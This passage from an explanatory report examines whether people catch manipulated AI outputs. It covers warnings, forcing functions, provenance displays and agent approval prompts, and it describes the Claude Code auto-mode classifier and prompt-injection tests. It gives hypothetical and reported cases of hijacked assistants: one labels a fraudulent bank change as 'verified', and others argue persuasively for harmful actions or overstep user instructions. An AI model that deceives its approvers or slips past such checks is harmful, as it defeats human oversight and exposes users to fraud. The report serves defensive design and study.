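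Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made every wrong explanation visibly wrong, and no attacker had shaped any of them. A real attacker would avoid obvious errors, such as a path that crosses a maze wall. He would prefer an explanation that is tedious to check, or one that passes the easiest check because he also controls the evidence. Highlighting a region of a scan would speed up a radiologist's work, but if an attacker had added a tumour to the scan, the highlight would lead her to the fake.

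A hiring assistant should therefore show the manager the line of the CV behind each claim. She could then spot invented praise in seconds, because no line would support it. She would still have to call a former employer to catch a lie in the CV's visible text.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A confidence score condenses a model's uncertainty into one number, which takes little effort to read. However, an attack that changes the model's answer usually changes the score as well.

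Many models first calculate a score for each answer and then convert it into a confidence. With two possible answers, a common conversion is:

*confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))*

A score of 0 gives 50% confidence, and a score of 3 gives 95%. A negative score means the model rates the other answer as more likely, so −3 gives 95% confidence in that answer.

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign by adding up small contributions from 10,000 pixels. The original photograph scores 3, so the model correctly identifies a stop sign with 95% confidence. An attacker then alters every pixel slightly, and each change lowers the score by 0.0008. No single change is visible, but together they lower the score by 8, to −5. The model now classifies the photograph as not showing a stop sign with 99.3% confidence, which is higher than its confidence in the correct answer.

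The score measures how strongly the input matches patterns the model has learned, not whether somebody arranged the input to produce that match. Real image models are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way. A model with a backdoor can give an equally high score to a sign that carries the trigger.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated overall and still mislead people about manipulated outputs. A well-calibrated model is right in about 95% of the cases where it gives 95% confidence. Suppose a hiring assistant gives 95% confidence for 1,000 recommendations, and 950 of them are right. Attackers then add 10 manipulated recommendations with the same confidence, all of them wrong. The assistant is now right in 950 of 1,010 cases, or 94.1%. An audit would find the scores almost perfectly calibrated, even though they were misleading in every case the attackers chose.

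Confidence that a chatbot expresses in words is even easier to fake, because "I am 95% sure" is text like the rest of the answer and a hidden instruction can dictate it. Modesty can also be faked. One of the explanation styles in *When AI Persuades* paired an investment recommendation with a statement of "only a 65% confidence level."

A low confidence score is still usually a good reason to check an output, though a high score is a poor reason to skip the check. An attacker who wants a person to accept an output has little reason to display low confidence, so a low score may come from an ordinary error, an unusual input or a clumsy attack. The exception is an attacker who lowers the model's confidence on purpose to overload the staff, as in the dual denial of decision attack.

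The display is more useful if a separate system estimates the uncertainty, for example by comparing the answers of several models. The attacker then has to fool them all with one input, which is harder but possible. Elsayed and colleagues altered images in ways that fooled ten image models at once. If all the models read the same poisoned document, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

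### Citations help people who open them

A citation can be a useful cue because it sends the reader to a source that the attacker may not control. But it can also increase trust without supporting the claim. In *When AI Persuades*, people trusted explanations with citations or statistics more in nearly every subject. The physiology textbook cited in the sample question is real, but a reader who only recognises the title still doesn't know whether the book supports the claim.

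The researchers propose having software look up every number and citation in an explanation and mark it as verified or unverifiable. The system could then block explanations with claims it can't verify. They did not build or test this. The check should catch invented sources, since software can quickly do the lookups that people find tedious. It would be less effective when a real source doesn't support the claim, as in the sample question, unless the software also compared the source with the claim.

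Checking each statement separately can also miss a false conclusion, as the bus tour illustrates, even when every fact in the explanation is true. And when an attacker has written the source, as with the planted search result in HAT-Lab, a match between claim and source shows only that the model copied the attacker's text accurately.

A better display would show the relevant passage and its publisher next to the claim. The reader can then judge in a few seconds whether the passage supports the claim, much as people could see whether a route crossed a wall. Deciding whether to trust the publisher takes longer and requires independent evidence.

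## Which warnings and interface designs make people check?

Designers can ask users to know about a risk, notice a sign of it, stop, think for themselves first, or check the output against something else. Showing the relevant passage next to a claim saves users from having to search for it. Many products instead display a warning that AI can make mistakes, which leaves users to find the passage themselves.

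| The interface asks the hiring manager to | How it does so | What it could catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | A notice at login says that applicants may try to manipulate the assistant | Any attack she can find on her own | She forgets it, and it doesn't tell her which ranking to doubt |
| Notice | An icon marks a ranking that draws on a suspicious CV | Attacks that software can detect | She stops seeing the icon |
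| Stop | A box blocks the screen until she responds | Attacks that software can detect | She closes the box without checking |
| Think first | She picks her own top five before she sees the assistant's | A bad ranking of candidates she is able to judge | It takes time, and she may make the same mistake as the model |
| Check | The ranking shows the line of the CV behind each claim | Claims that the evidence contradicts | The attacker wrote the evidence too |

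A notice, an icon or an alert gives a recruiter reason to doubt the ranking, but she still has to find out whether it is wrong. She can check it against her own shortlist or the text of the CV.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind HAT-Lab, tested only warnings meant to inform people, get their attention or make them stop. Even with the interrupting alert, people missed the manipulation in most tasks. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt people and also make checking easy. The second recommendation is plausible, but it rests on comparing different tasks, such as cover letters and ride prices. Unlike the maze experiments, this experiment never made the same task easier to check.

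### What browser warnings can teach

Some evidence comes from web browsers, which have long warned people about dangerous sites. This evidence is indirect because no AI is involved, but browser makers can observe how millions of people respond to warnings when their own passwords and computers are at risk.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews older laboratory studies. In one, eye-tracking software showed that none of 16 people looked at the padlock or other signs of a secure connection while browsing normally. In another, researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails that led to phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. With a passive warning in Internet Explorer, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. With warnings that interrupted people, it succeeded 45% of the time in Internet Explorer and never in Firefox. Interrupting people helped, but the difference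 between the two browsers suggests that how the software interrupts them also matters a good deal.

Akhawe and Felt then measured how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. The table shows the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
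| The site is a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. An identity warning can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only misconfigured something. People may have learned to ignore identity warnings because they were often false. The warnings also differed in wording and appearance, so the figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

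These rates are much lower than in two earlier laboratory studies, where between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox identity warning. In one of those studies, 46% of participants explained that they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. HAT-Lab's participants had the same reasons to continue, so real users might take an interrupting alert more seriously, provided it is usually right.

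Technical skill did not obviously make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be more willing to take risks, although the pattern did not hold for every warning.

### Which changes to a warning made a difference

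Chrome users clicked through identity warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. To test whether the warnings' design caused the difference, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to see the usual warning, a copy of Firefox's, or a variation on either (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). They recorded 130,754 warnings during ordinary browsing in August 2013.

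| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a picture of a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy in Google's colours and style | 55.8% |

The copy of Firefox's warning reduced click-through by about 12 percentage points. The real warning also ended with a pop-up window, which the researchers estimate would have reduced click-through by another 8 points. Design therefore accounts for between a third and half of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

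Part of the remaining difference in click-through rates may come from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox could remember that a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site when warned but visits another nine times despite its warning. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she made the same decisions in both. A company that measures how often its staff dismiss AI warnings could misread its figures in the same way.

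The pictures had little effect, although the researchers had expected a staring face to make people more cautious. Requiring an extra click did not help much either. Bypassing the copied warning took two clicks, and 98% of the people who made the first also made the second, apparently because they had already decided to proceed. The pop-up in the real Firefox gave more technical information, and about 15% of the people who reached it turned back.

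The copy therefore probably succeeded because of its text, layout and choice of default button. It avoided jargon, told people what they could do about the risk, and made the safe choice obvious.

People rarely open details that are behind a link. They clicked "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Chrome stated the specific problem in the warning's main text, which seems to have affected decisions. People clicked through 57.4% of warnings when the site's certificate, its digital proof of identity, had expired, and 81.8% when the certificate came from an issuer the browser did not trust. Firefox named the problem only in the pop-up, where it made little difference to what people did. If an AI assistant puts its sources behind a "learn more" link, few people will probably read them.

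### Why warnings wear out

Habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats, begins very early with warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and dropped further after that. Habituation was weaker with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

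People can pay less attention to a warning without making worse decisions, since they may recognise it at a glance and still obey it. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore measured behaviour over three weeks. Participants downloaded and rated three phone apps each weekday. Before installing an app, they saw which permissions it requested, and about a third of these warnings included a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 participants and changed in appearance for the other 47.

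People who saw an unchanging warning rejected 87% of the risky apps at first and 55% after three weeks. People who saw a changing warning also began at 87%, but they still rejected 76% after three weeks. Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. A break of a day or more partly restored their caution.

None of the risky apps did any harm, so participants may also have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance et al. acknowledge this but note that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, so this can't easily explain the difference between the groups. Changing a warning's appearance seems to slow habituation, but it wouldn't help with a warning that people rightly ignore because it is usually wrong.

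Browser users showed a similar pattern. Chrome users clicked through half of the most common type of identity warning within about 1.7 seconds, but took 2.2 to 2.7 seconds for two rarer types. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue and advise designers to estimate how many warnings a system will produce before building it. For an AI assistant, that estimate should include warnings an attacker can trigger on purpose. If an attacker sends twenty clumsy manipulations that each set off an alert, users may pay much less attention to the twenty-first.

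HAT-Lab could not measure any of this in a single short session. Its result for the interrupting alert is closer to what an employer would see on the first day than after a month.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that disrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of a decision so that a person thinks the case through. Medicine uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. With an AI, the simplest version is to have the person give their own answer before seeing the model's.

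Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment with 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of flavour and carbohydrates. It misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

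Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they clicked a button. Another group worked without AI. The table covers only the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs | No AI |
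|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly chose | 64% | 48% | |
| Made the best swap | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Made the swap the AI wrongly suggested | 30% | 26% | |

For the choice of ingredient, forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. For the complete swap, the drop from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant, although people found the best swap more often with forcing. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than those who had never seen the AI's advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

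Across all the meals, people made the best swap 35% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 33% with forcing, compared with 17% without AI. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, so these averages imply that it lowered the success rate when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would reduce the number of correct decisions overall when attacks are rare. For example, if attackers manipulated 100 of 10,000 outputs and the rest were correct, forcing would lead to about 6 more correct decisions on the manipulated outputs and almost 500 fewer on the others. It would then be worth using only where acting on a manipulated output does far more damage than rejecting a good one.

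Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences were not significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation between higher ratings for trust and preference and worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by asking employees which one they like could therefore choose one that protects them less.

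The researchers also checked who benefited from forcing, using a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it, forcing raised the share of wrongly labelled meals for which they found the best swap from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, so the inequality may depend on how hard the task is.

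Conditions here were favourable for thinking first, because all of these participants could see the meal and the AI's errors did not change the photograph. Thinking first would not have helped the radiologists who saw the same fake tumours as the model. A traveller who has to guess a competitor's fare before an agent reports it has nothing to base the guess on.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models often produce a plan before a long piece of work so that the user can correct it early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether asking people questions about the plan makes them more critical. Their test is related to the meal experiment but differs from it because people saw the AI's work before they had to think.

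In the main study, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the matching drafts repeated these mistakes. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered the questions assigned to their group, and then judged it again.

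One group of participants had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental workload. Combining the two sets had no clear benefit and may have been harmful. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on users' preferences.

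These were ordinary errors, each visible in the plan. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately excluded cases where the draft departs from the plan. An attacker would want such a departure, so that a hijacked assistant could show a sensible plan and then do something else. Asking about the plan's assumptions might catch a manipulated goal or a strange step, but it can't reveal an action that the plan omits.

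### Showing where an answer came from

A provenance display shows which sources an output is based on. For security, it is most useful for marking untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written. For example, a summary of a finance chief's inbox could show a sentence taken from an outside email on a coloured background, with the sender's address beside it. The finance chief could then see that the claim "the supplier has been approved" came from the supplier.

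The display of sources has to come from software that the language model cannot alter. If the model writes its own source labels, a hidden instruction can make it label an attacker's claim as company policy. Even an accurate label may be incomplete, because a document can influence an answer without being quoted in it. A list of everything the model read is less precise but more dependable, since ordinary software can record which files the model opened. If the list for a question about internal budgets includes an outside email, the user has reason to check that email.

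Showing the original document is simpler, but it should be the version the model received. The recruiter who found a hidden instruction in a CV found it by turning all the text black. A hiring assistant could do the same automatically and highlight any text a person would not have seen on the page. This would catch the white line and the invisible lists of skills, but not invented experience written in ordinary black type.

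*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the parts of an image a model relied on with the parts people look at. An explanation map highlights the parts that most influenced the model's answer. A second model, trained on records of people's gaze or on areas they marked as important, predicts where a person would look. If people would look at the word on a stop sign but the map highlights a sticker in the corner, something may be wrong.

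The disagreement could also come from an unusual object or a badly trained model, so it is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove an attack. Attackers can alter explanation maps to hide what they did, and McCoppin and colleagues cite work showing that models of human attention are vulnerable too. In their prototype, people view images with explanation maps and sort the images into "poisoned" and "benign", and the software uses their answers to train a detector. The paper lists questions for future tests, such as which explanations people find useful, but reports no results from users.

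The least informative designs have the strongest evidence from tests under attack. Li and colleagues tested three warnings on people whose agents had been compromised. They recommend giving people provenance they can act on, but none of their warnings did so. Buçinca and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing designs on real people, but the errors weren't crafted to get past those designs.

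### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads invoices and prepares payments for a clerk to release. An attacker imitates a regular supplier and emails an invoice for $18,000 with a new account number. The attacker also includes hidden text instructing the assistant to describe the change as verified. The clerk reads, "The supplier has changed banks. New details verified."

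The company handles 1,000 invoices a year. Twenty of them contain genuine changes of bank details, and one contains this fraudulent change. Finding the supplier's stored record takes the clerk five minutes, and phoning the supplier takes another five.

| Design | What the clerk sees | Work needed to expose the fraud | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Find the record and phone: 10 minutes | The invoice and the assistant's report |
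| Alert | "This account number differs from our records." | Find the record and phone: 10 minutes | The invoice and the report, but not the alert |
| Side-by-side view | The old and new account numbers, the sender's address and the stored phone number | Phone: 5 minutes | The new details, but not the stored ones |

The disclaimer applies equally to all 1,000 invoices. Looking up the record for each one would take 83 hours a year, not counting phone calls, so the clerk will almost certainly not do it. She also sees a specific statement that the details are verified, while the disclaimer is only a general warning that AI can be wrong.

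The alert narrows the work to 21 invoices. Ordinary software can generate it by comparing two account numbers, which is easier than detecting an attack. If the comparison runs outside the assistant, the attacker's hidden text can't switch the alert off. Habituation should also be a smaller problem with fewer than two alerts a month than it was with five warnings a day. But 20 of the 21 alerts concern honest suppliers, and dismissing an alert takes two seconds while checking it takes ten minutes. The assistant has also given the clerk a reason to dismiss the alert by leading them to expect the numbers to differ.

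The side-by-side view would expose an attack in which the assistant quietly replaced the account number. Here the attacker has announced the change, so the clerk learns nothing new from seeing the two numbers together. A misspelt sender's address might reveal the fraud, but a careful attacker could break into the supplier's real email account and write from there.

To find out whether the new account details are genuine, the clerk has to call the supplier on the stored phone number shown in the display. She must not use the number on the invoice, because the attacker may answer it. Putting the stored number next to the new account details halves the time the check takes. Calling about all 21 changes would take only an hour and 45 minutes a year and could prevent an $18,000 loss.

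A check against the stored record works only while that record remains independent evidence. If the assistant can edit supplier records, an attacker can first send an email that reports only a new phone number, which nobody has much reason to question, and then send the invoice a month later.

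## Can a person's approval stop a hijacked AI agent?

The clerk in the invoice example makes the final decision on every payment. Many AI agents give their users similar control through approval prompts. A prompt can stop a hijacked agent only if the harmful action triggers one, the prompt shows what the agent is about to do, and the person recognises the danger. In EchoLeak, data could leave without an approval prompt.

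### From proposal to action

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice has hijacked the assistant, which now tries to pay the attacker. A language model cannot move money itself, so it writes a request that names a tool, such as the company's payment system, and gives details such as the account number and amount. The software around the model holds the request and shows the clerk a prompt. If she clicks "Allow", the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then proposes its next step.

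A person's approval does little to stop a hijacked AI agent unless the agent's proposal, the text on the person's screen and the action the software takes all match.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits a detail | It shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not the account number | Software shows every detail that affects the outcome |
| The agent describes its own request | "Routine payment, details verified" | Software builds the prompt from the request itself |
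| The contents change after approval | The clerk approves a list of payments, and the list changes before the bank receives it | Software ties the approval to the exact contents and asks again if they change |
| The approval covers too much | She clicks "don't ask again" for all payments | Each approval has a limit on amount, recipient and time |

These fixes work only if the agent can't alter the software that displays the prompt. Even when the prompt is accurate, the clerk may approve a fraud, because the account number it shows can still be the attacker's.

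When a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the programmer often sees little of what the command will do. A short, familiar command may start a script stored elsewhere in the project. The prompt shows the script's name but not its contents, and the agent may have edited the script an hour earlier.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people overseeing an agent need to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error becomes a serious one. An approval prompt gives a person control at the right moment, but it often shows her very little of what she is controlling.

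### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company attributes approval fatigue to repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

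People may be approving an agent's requests without reviewing them carefully, but a high approval rate alone can't show it. Most requests are legitimate, so someone who reviewed every one perfectly would also approve nearly all of them.

This example assumes that 2 of 1,000 requests are malicious. It also assumes that an attentive person refuses 66% of malicious requests and 7% of legitimate ones, while an inattentive person refuses 7% of all requests at random. None of these figures are measurements from a real workplace.

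| | Attacks stopped | Attacks let through | Legitimate actions refused | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 1.3 | 0.7 | 70 | 93% |
| Inattentive person | 0.1 | 1.9 | 70 | 93% |

Both people approve 93% of requests, but the attentive one stops more than nine times as many attacks. A company that looks only at approval rates could not tell them apart.

The attentive person's job is also discouraging, because about 70 of the roughly 71 requests she refuses are legitimate, and each of those refusals delays her own work. Refusing an attack may not end it, because a hijacked agent can propose something similar a minute later. If she judges each attempt independently and refuses 66% of them, there is a 71% chance that she approves at least one of three attempts.

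Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people out. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many of these users presumably decided that the prompts weren't worth the interruption.

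### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The swap changed only the displayed text, so approving it was harmless. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

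Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles how people get used to browser warnings. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they refused, and it had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to remove most of the prompts. Real developers may well be more careful, but they would have to be about five times as good to match the attentive person in the example.

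Players caught most, but not all, of the malicious commands in a browser game that Wirbelwind's *Continue?* presented on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They have 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an AI coding agent, some of them malicious. The maker's own analysis, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, found that the average player missed about 34% of the threats, based on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

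| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files the task does not need, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players were good at spotting commands that visibly wreck something and much worse at spotting ones that quietly read a password. They did worst with commands that started a script with a familiar name. Across three of these commands, they missed the attack 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. The agent's log showed the scripts' suspicious contents just above the prompt.

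Players who caught more threats often blocked more safe commands too. Players refused a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In an early version, players could do well by denying everything as fast as possible, until the maker changed it.

The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. The paid testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and nobody had told them to look for it. This probably explains much of why the players caught 66% and the testers 14%, although the people and the commands also differed. Time pressure may have lowered the players' catch rate, but attacks in everyday work are rare and unexpected, as they were for the testers, and that similarity seems to matter most.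 At the testers' rate, a person would miss an average of 1.7 of the two attacks in the example.

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a pilot study presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, has students review an agent's requests in classrooms. Some of the requests contain planted misbehaviour, such as a changed detail, an omitted side effect or a misleading summary. The study compares a plain confirmation button, a step where students predict what the action will do, and verification questions written by the agent. It also counts how often students flag clean requests, which Anthropic did not report for its testers. The abstract gives no results.

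### Letting another model decide

Anthropic responded to the 93% figure with auto mode, which it introduced in March 2026 and made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. In this mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without asking. A classifier, itself a language model, reviews other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

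The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't use explanations to influence the classifier's decision, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The classifier still has to recognise that the action goes beyond what the user asked for.

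In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%.

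Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

None of these tests involved an outsider trying to hijack the agent. To test this, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

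OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fell for 19.0% of the attacks when it ran with full access and the GPT-5.6 Sol model. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, it fell for 5.8%, a reduction of about 70%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against Codex might succeed more often. OpenAI has also updated its reviewer since the test.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier post, it concedes that someone who carefully checks every action may lose some safety by switching to auto mode, though the testers' results suggest that few people check that carefully for long.

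### When the agent argues for its own request

People who approve requests, unlike Anthropic's classifier, usually read the agent's explanation first, and a hijacked agent can use that explanation to win their approval. Human-agent trust exploitation is the ninth risk (ASI09) in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP (2025). In its post announcing the list, OWASP describes confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions.

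Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, explains in *Agentic Security* that attackers exploit people's excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. In his example, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. An attacker has influenced that verification by planting a false entry in the assistant's memory, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. According to SC Media, OWASP also warns that agents can exploit people's tendency to defer to apparent experts.

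OWASP says the risks on its list are not theoretical. Its announcement cites real incidents for some of them, such as memory poisoning, but none for ASI09, so it does not show how common ASI09 attacks are. The experiments on manipulated explanations at least make the risk plausible.

Sotiropoulos's general advice includes requiring approval for each action. That gives a person more chances to stop an attack, but also more persuasive explanations to read. A safer approval prompt would show the facts of the request first and hide the agent's argument until the person asks for it. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse at catching overstepping when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Nobody has shown that the same is true of people, but it would be easy to test.

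For ASI09, SecureFlag, a security training company, recommends making previews read-only so that viewing an action can't trigger any part of it. It also suggests a button for reporting suspicious behaviour, which could temporarily lock the agent. A user who suspects that an agent has been hijacked needs a way to stop it altogether, because refusing one action leaves it free to propose another.

### Giving a reason before saying yes

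Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and skill that the job requires. They propose asking people questions at high-stakes moments, called reasoning probes, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also favour having people decide first, as some participants did in the meal experiment.

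To answer that question truthfully, the clerk would have to cite the assistant's claim that the details are verified. Writing this down might make her notice that she has no evidence of her own. A similar question worked best in the experiment on execution plans, but only against ordinary errors. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposal.

The main drawback is time. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering for all 1,000 requests would take more than eight hours, while answering for the 20 riskiest would take ten minutes. People may also paste in the same reason every time, in which case the probe protects no better than an approval button and takes longer. The questions should come from fixed software, because a hijacked agent that writes its own could steer the person away from the problem. Sabri's pilot is designed to test that danger.

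Like Tag and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting test cases with known answers, which would measure how often overseers catch bad requests, something the approval rate doesn't show. However, they warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge the overseers' performance. The planted errors would also make bad requests more common, so people might be more alert during the test than usual.

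They also recommend that the person who approves an action not benefit from it. This is hard to arrange with most agents, because the person who sees the prompt is the one waiting for the agent to finish. A company could still have a second employee approve payments above a certain amount.

Evidence that overseeing agents damages people's abilities in the long run is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on research into other kinds of automation. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The case for fewer and better prompts doesn't depend on whether this long-term damage occurs, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands within a single session.

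### Asking less often

If people have only so much attention to give, the software can save it for fewer decisions.

| Approach | What the person still decides | How an attack could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the person's answers | Requests where the prediction is uncertain | The software grants something she would have allowed by mistake |
| Approve a plan | The steps, once, before work begins | The agent departs from the plan |
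| Ask only before irreversible acts | Payments, permanent deletions, data leaving the company | The software treats a harmful act as harmless |

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could predict which personal data people would let an agent share. They presented invented scenarios in areas such as travel, health and finance to 205 people in the United States. For each piece of data, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen.

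The researchers' software combined a language model, which received a person's earlier decisions, with a second model that identified people who had decided similarly. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. High-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the requests.

Accuracy fell to 66.9% for people with no earlier decisions to learn from. Granting every request would have been slightly more accurate, at 69%, because people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data. Accuracy rose to 77.7% when there was a record of a person's decisions on one to four tasks.

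Even the 85.1% may be too high, because Wu and colleagues tested only "always" and "never" answers. They left out cases where people wanted the agent to ask again, which were probably harder to predict. The software also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had denied, so it would need to leave decisions about sensitive data to the person.

Software that predicts what people would allow has a more basic problem with hijacked agents, because people allow things they shouldn't. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and software trained on such decisions can learn to repeat them. It might still catch an agent that requests something unusual for the task, such as a passport number to book a restaurant.

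Approving a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, and people seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many users who reject a plan may just want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a malicious step.

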